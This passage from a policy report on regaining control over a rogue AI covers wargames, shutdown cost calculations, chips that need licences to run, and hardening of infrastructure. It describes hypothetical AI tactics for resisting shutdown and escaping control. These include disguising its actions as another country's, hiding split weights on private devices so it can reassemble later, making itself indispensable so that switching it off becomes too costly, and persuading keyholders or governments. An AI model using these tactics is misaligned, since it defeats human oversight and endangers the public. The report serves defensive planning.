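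Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The participants suggested strengthening the defences of military communications and essential services, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, what to unplug first, or how to reach all the companies involved, some of them abroad. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

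That pessimism is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The doubts about a shutdown are more informative. They came up in all four sessions, and participants said the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan a shutdown of compromised systems.

A machine that had openly recommended the end of humanity would be an obvious suspect if a catastrophe began, so officials might spend less time working out who was responsible. But the machine could try to gain time by making its actions look like another country's. The deception would not have to last long, since in the simulation a week of uncertainty was enough for the agents to spread.

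A participant in a different exercise, held in Washington, has described an even worse outcome. The players recognised the danger and unplugged all the servers, with international cooperation, but locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with it. They largely agreed that they had lost. This is one person's recollection of a game, so it cannot show how likely this outcome is.

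### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, into cases where people could regain control only by making extreme sacrifices and cases where they could not regain it at all. The first kind calls for an emergency plan. Such a plan would be useless in the second kind, so people have to act beforehand, by changing the world so that the same event would be of the first kind. For example, if an AI could take permanent control of the power grid by hacking it, engineers could install manual switches that no software can bypass.

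Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. Many AI systems might interact so quickly that they cause a disaster none of them was aiming for. Automatic cut-offs suit this case, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. An AI that resisted people would adapt to their actions, so they would need a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until they were sure it was safe to lift.

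| Scale of the response | An accident | An AI that resists |
|---|---|---|
| One facility at most | Automatic cut-offs | Isolate the system, or send other AI against it |
| Major restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, and networks split into separate parts | Shut down networks and data centres, with other countries' help |
| Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Cut power and halt production, despite catastrophic damage |

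Gruetzemacher expects few cases to fall between the first two rows. An AI that has escaped from one data centre has probably reached many more than two or three, so a local problem could become a national emergency in a single step.

The AI could also return after people had stopped its activity. Before people contained it, it could split up its weights and hide the pieces on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that followed the news. When the news suggested that people were relaxing their restrictions, the program would reassemble the AI, which could then use what it had learned from its first attempt. According to Gruetzemacher, the one sure way to prevent this is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely, or until people have replaced the affected computers and networks.

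The hidden copies also make the division hard to apply. People who had shut down every copy they knew of could not be certain that they had regained control. They might learn only after turning everything back on that the case had been impossible.

### The price of shutdown

A widespread shutdown of power and industry would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that people should take a measure only when the threatened damage is at least about as great as the damage the measure would do.

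Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine might soon kill all 8 billion people, and that shutting it down would itself kill 100 million. If the shutdown is certain to work, it saves lives on average when the chance that the machine will kill everyone is above 1.25% (100 million ÷ 8 billion). If the shutdown has only a one-in-four chance of working, the threat must be more than 5% likely.

| Deaths caused by the shutdown | Threat needed if it is sure to work | Threat needed if it works one time in four |
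|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.25% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 12.5% | 36% |

The second row could describe the same society some years later, when it relies on the machine for food distribution, medicine and electricity. Its leaders would need much stronger evidence to justify a shutdown, although the machine might be no less dangerous. A machine could take advantage of this by making itself useful and waiting until leaders would no longer consider shutting it down, so that it would not need to protect the off switch.

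The calculation changes if the machine has only recommended that people stop having children. The advice itself kills no one, so a shutdown that killed 100 million people to silence the machine would be very hard to defend. People would also still remember the advice. Measures this drastic make sense only against a machine that is imposing its plan on people or about to.

Gruetzemacher proposes to address dependence by making the shutdown less harmful. Governments could store food, protect medical supplies and prepare backup power, which would make leaders more willing to act in time. These preparations would also be useful in other disasters and would not require slowing AI development. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

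Preparation might also deter an AI by giving it more reason to expect that people would use the switch. This would work only if the AI had more to lose by acting than by waiting for a better moment or giving up its plan. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected people to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### Chips that run only with permission

If every AI chip needed regular permission to work, people could stop a machine without knowing where it was. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes building this requirement into the chips used in data centres. A protected component in each chip would check for a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and the chip would not run without one. Some companies already sell hardware that works this way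 for commercial reasons.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. An AI that had taken over a data centre could do the same. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops if it receives no renewal.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip could not do without. A block would work as follows:

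1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it returns a licence, signed with a secret key, that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops.

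An old licence would not work, because the block would have generated a new number. To unlock the chip by tampering with it, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 chip.

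Petrie suggests that chip licences could last for days, so that a network failure would not immediately stop hospitals and businesses from using their chips. But a machine could then keep running for days after people refused to renew its licences. Hour-long licences would stop it sooner but cause far more accidental shutdowns.

Licensed chips would also make an internet shutdown more useful, because it could stop the machine's computing as well as slow its communications. Today a data centre can keep computing after it loses its connection. If its chips needed new licences, they would stop when the old ones ran out, unless somebody delivered more by another route.

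Anyone who stole the secret keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, and in the most ambitious version it is a hostile state. Neither is a good stand-in for a superintelligence, which might find a flaw in the design or persuade the people who held the keys.

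### What the licences would need

CNAS says that before companies could use this system, engineers would have to make existing security features much harder to defeat, since most were not built to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. It estimates that this would take leading companies between 18 months and four years. Governments would also need to know who owned the chips and sometimes inspect them for tampering. But only a few allied countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, so those countries could require the system in all new advanced chips.

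Ansari, writing two years later, judges that off-switches inside chips still need research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Development and rollout together would take between five and a half and eight years. If companies began serious work in January 2027, the off-switch system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A superintelligence might arrive before then, and even one that arrived later could use older chips without off-switches.

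Many countries would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could disable. Licences could require signatures from several governments. If all had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. That would help to stop a dangerous machine, but it would also let each government threaten the others' economies. A majority rule would reduce that power, but a machine could then keep its licence by convincing most of the governments.

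The United States has been slow to adopt even the milder measures. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them.

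The bill would not create an off-switch, as its supporters emphasise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees with Nvidia's demand for "no kill switches". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Supporters have good reasons to oppose a remote switch, since criminals or hostile states might take control of it. But without one, the bill would not give people the power CNAS described.

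### Building a world that is harder to take over

People could protect the things the machine would need to control instead of stopping its computers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible because even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. In their example, an AI tries to read a secret message between two people, Alice and Bob. As the AI becomes more capable, Alice and Bob keep their keys offline, block radio signals, and finally use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. No amount of intelligence can recover a message from the coded text alone if the key is truly random and stays secret.

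The AI could still try to get the key from Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion might fail, that an attempt might give the AI away, and that people can require several keyholders to agree. They want defences that slow the AI down and expose what it is doing, so that people have time to respond, but they don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no connection to the internet. The post argues that the world contains too many things to protect, including weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars, and that strengthening them all could take years. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to guard against. The post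 still supports the effort because such defences would work whoever had built the machine, and would help even against a model with open weights.

Some arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Suppose that five people must all agree before anyone can give a power station new instructions, and that the machine has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of them. The chance that it persuades all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if the machine could try this at 1,000 power stations, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 91%. On average, though, it would fail about 400 times before its first success, and people who had refused could warn the others. The machine would be more likely to persuade all five people at a station if one argument tended to work on everybody.

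Requiring five people to agree helps only when the rule applies to giving the machine access. If all five had to agree to cut the machine's power, it would need to persuade only one of them to object, and it would have an 83% chance of doing so. People who design these systems should therefore make it hard to start or reconnect a machine and easy to stop one. Chip licences that need every government's signature would serve this aim, but a law that required every government to approve a shutdown would make the machine harder to stop.
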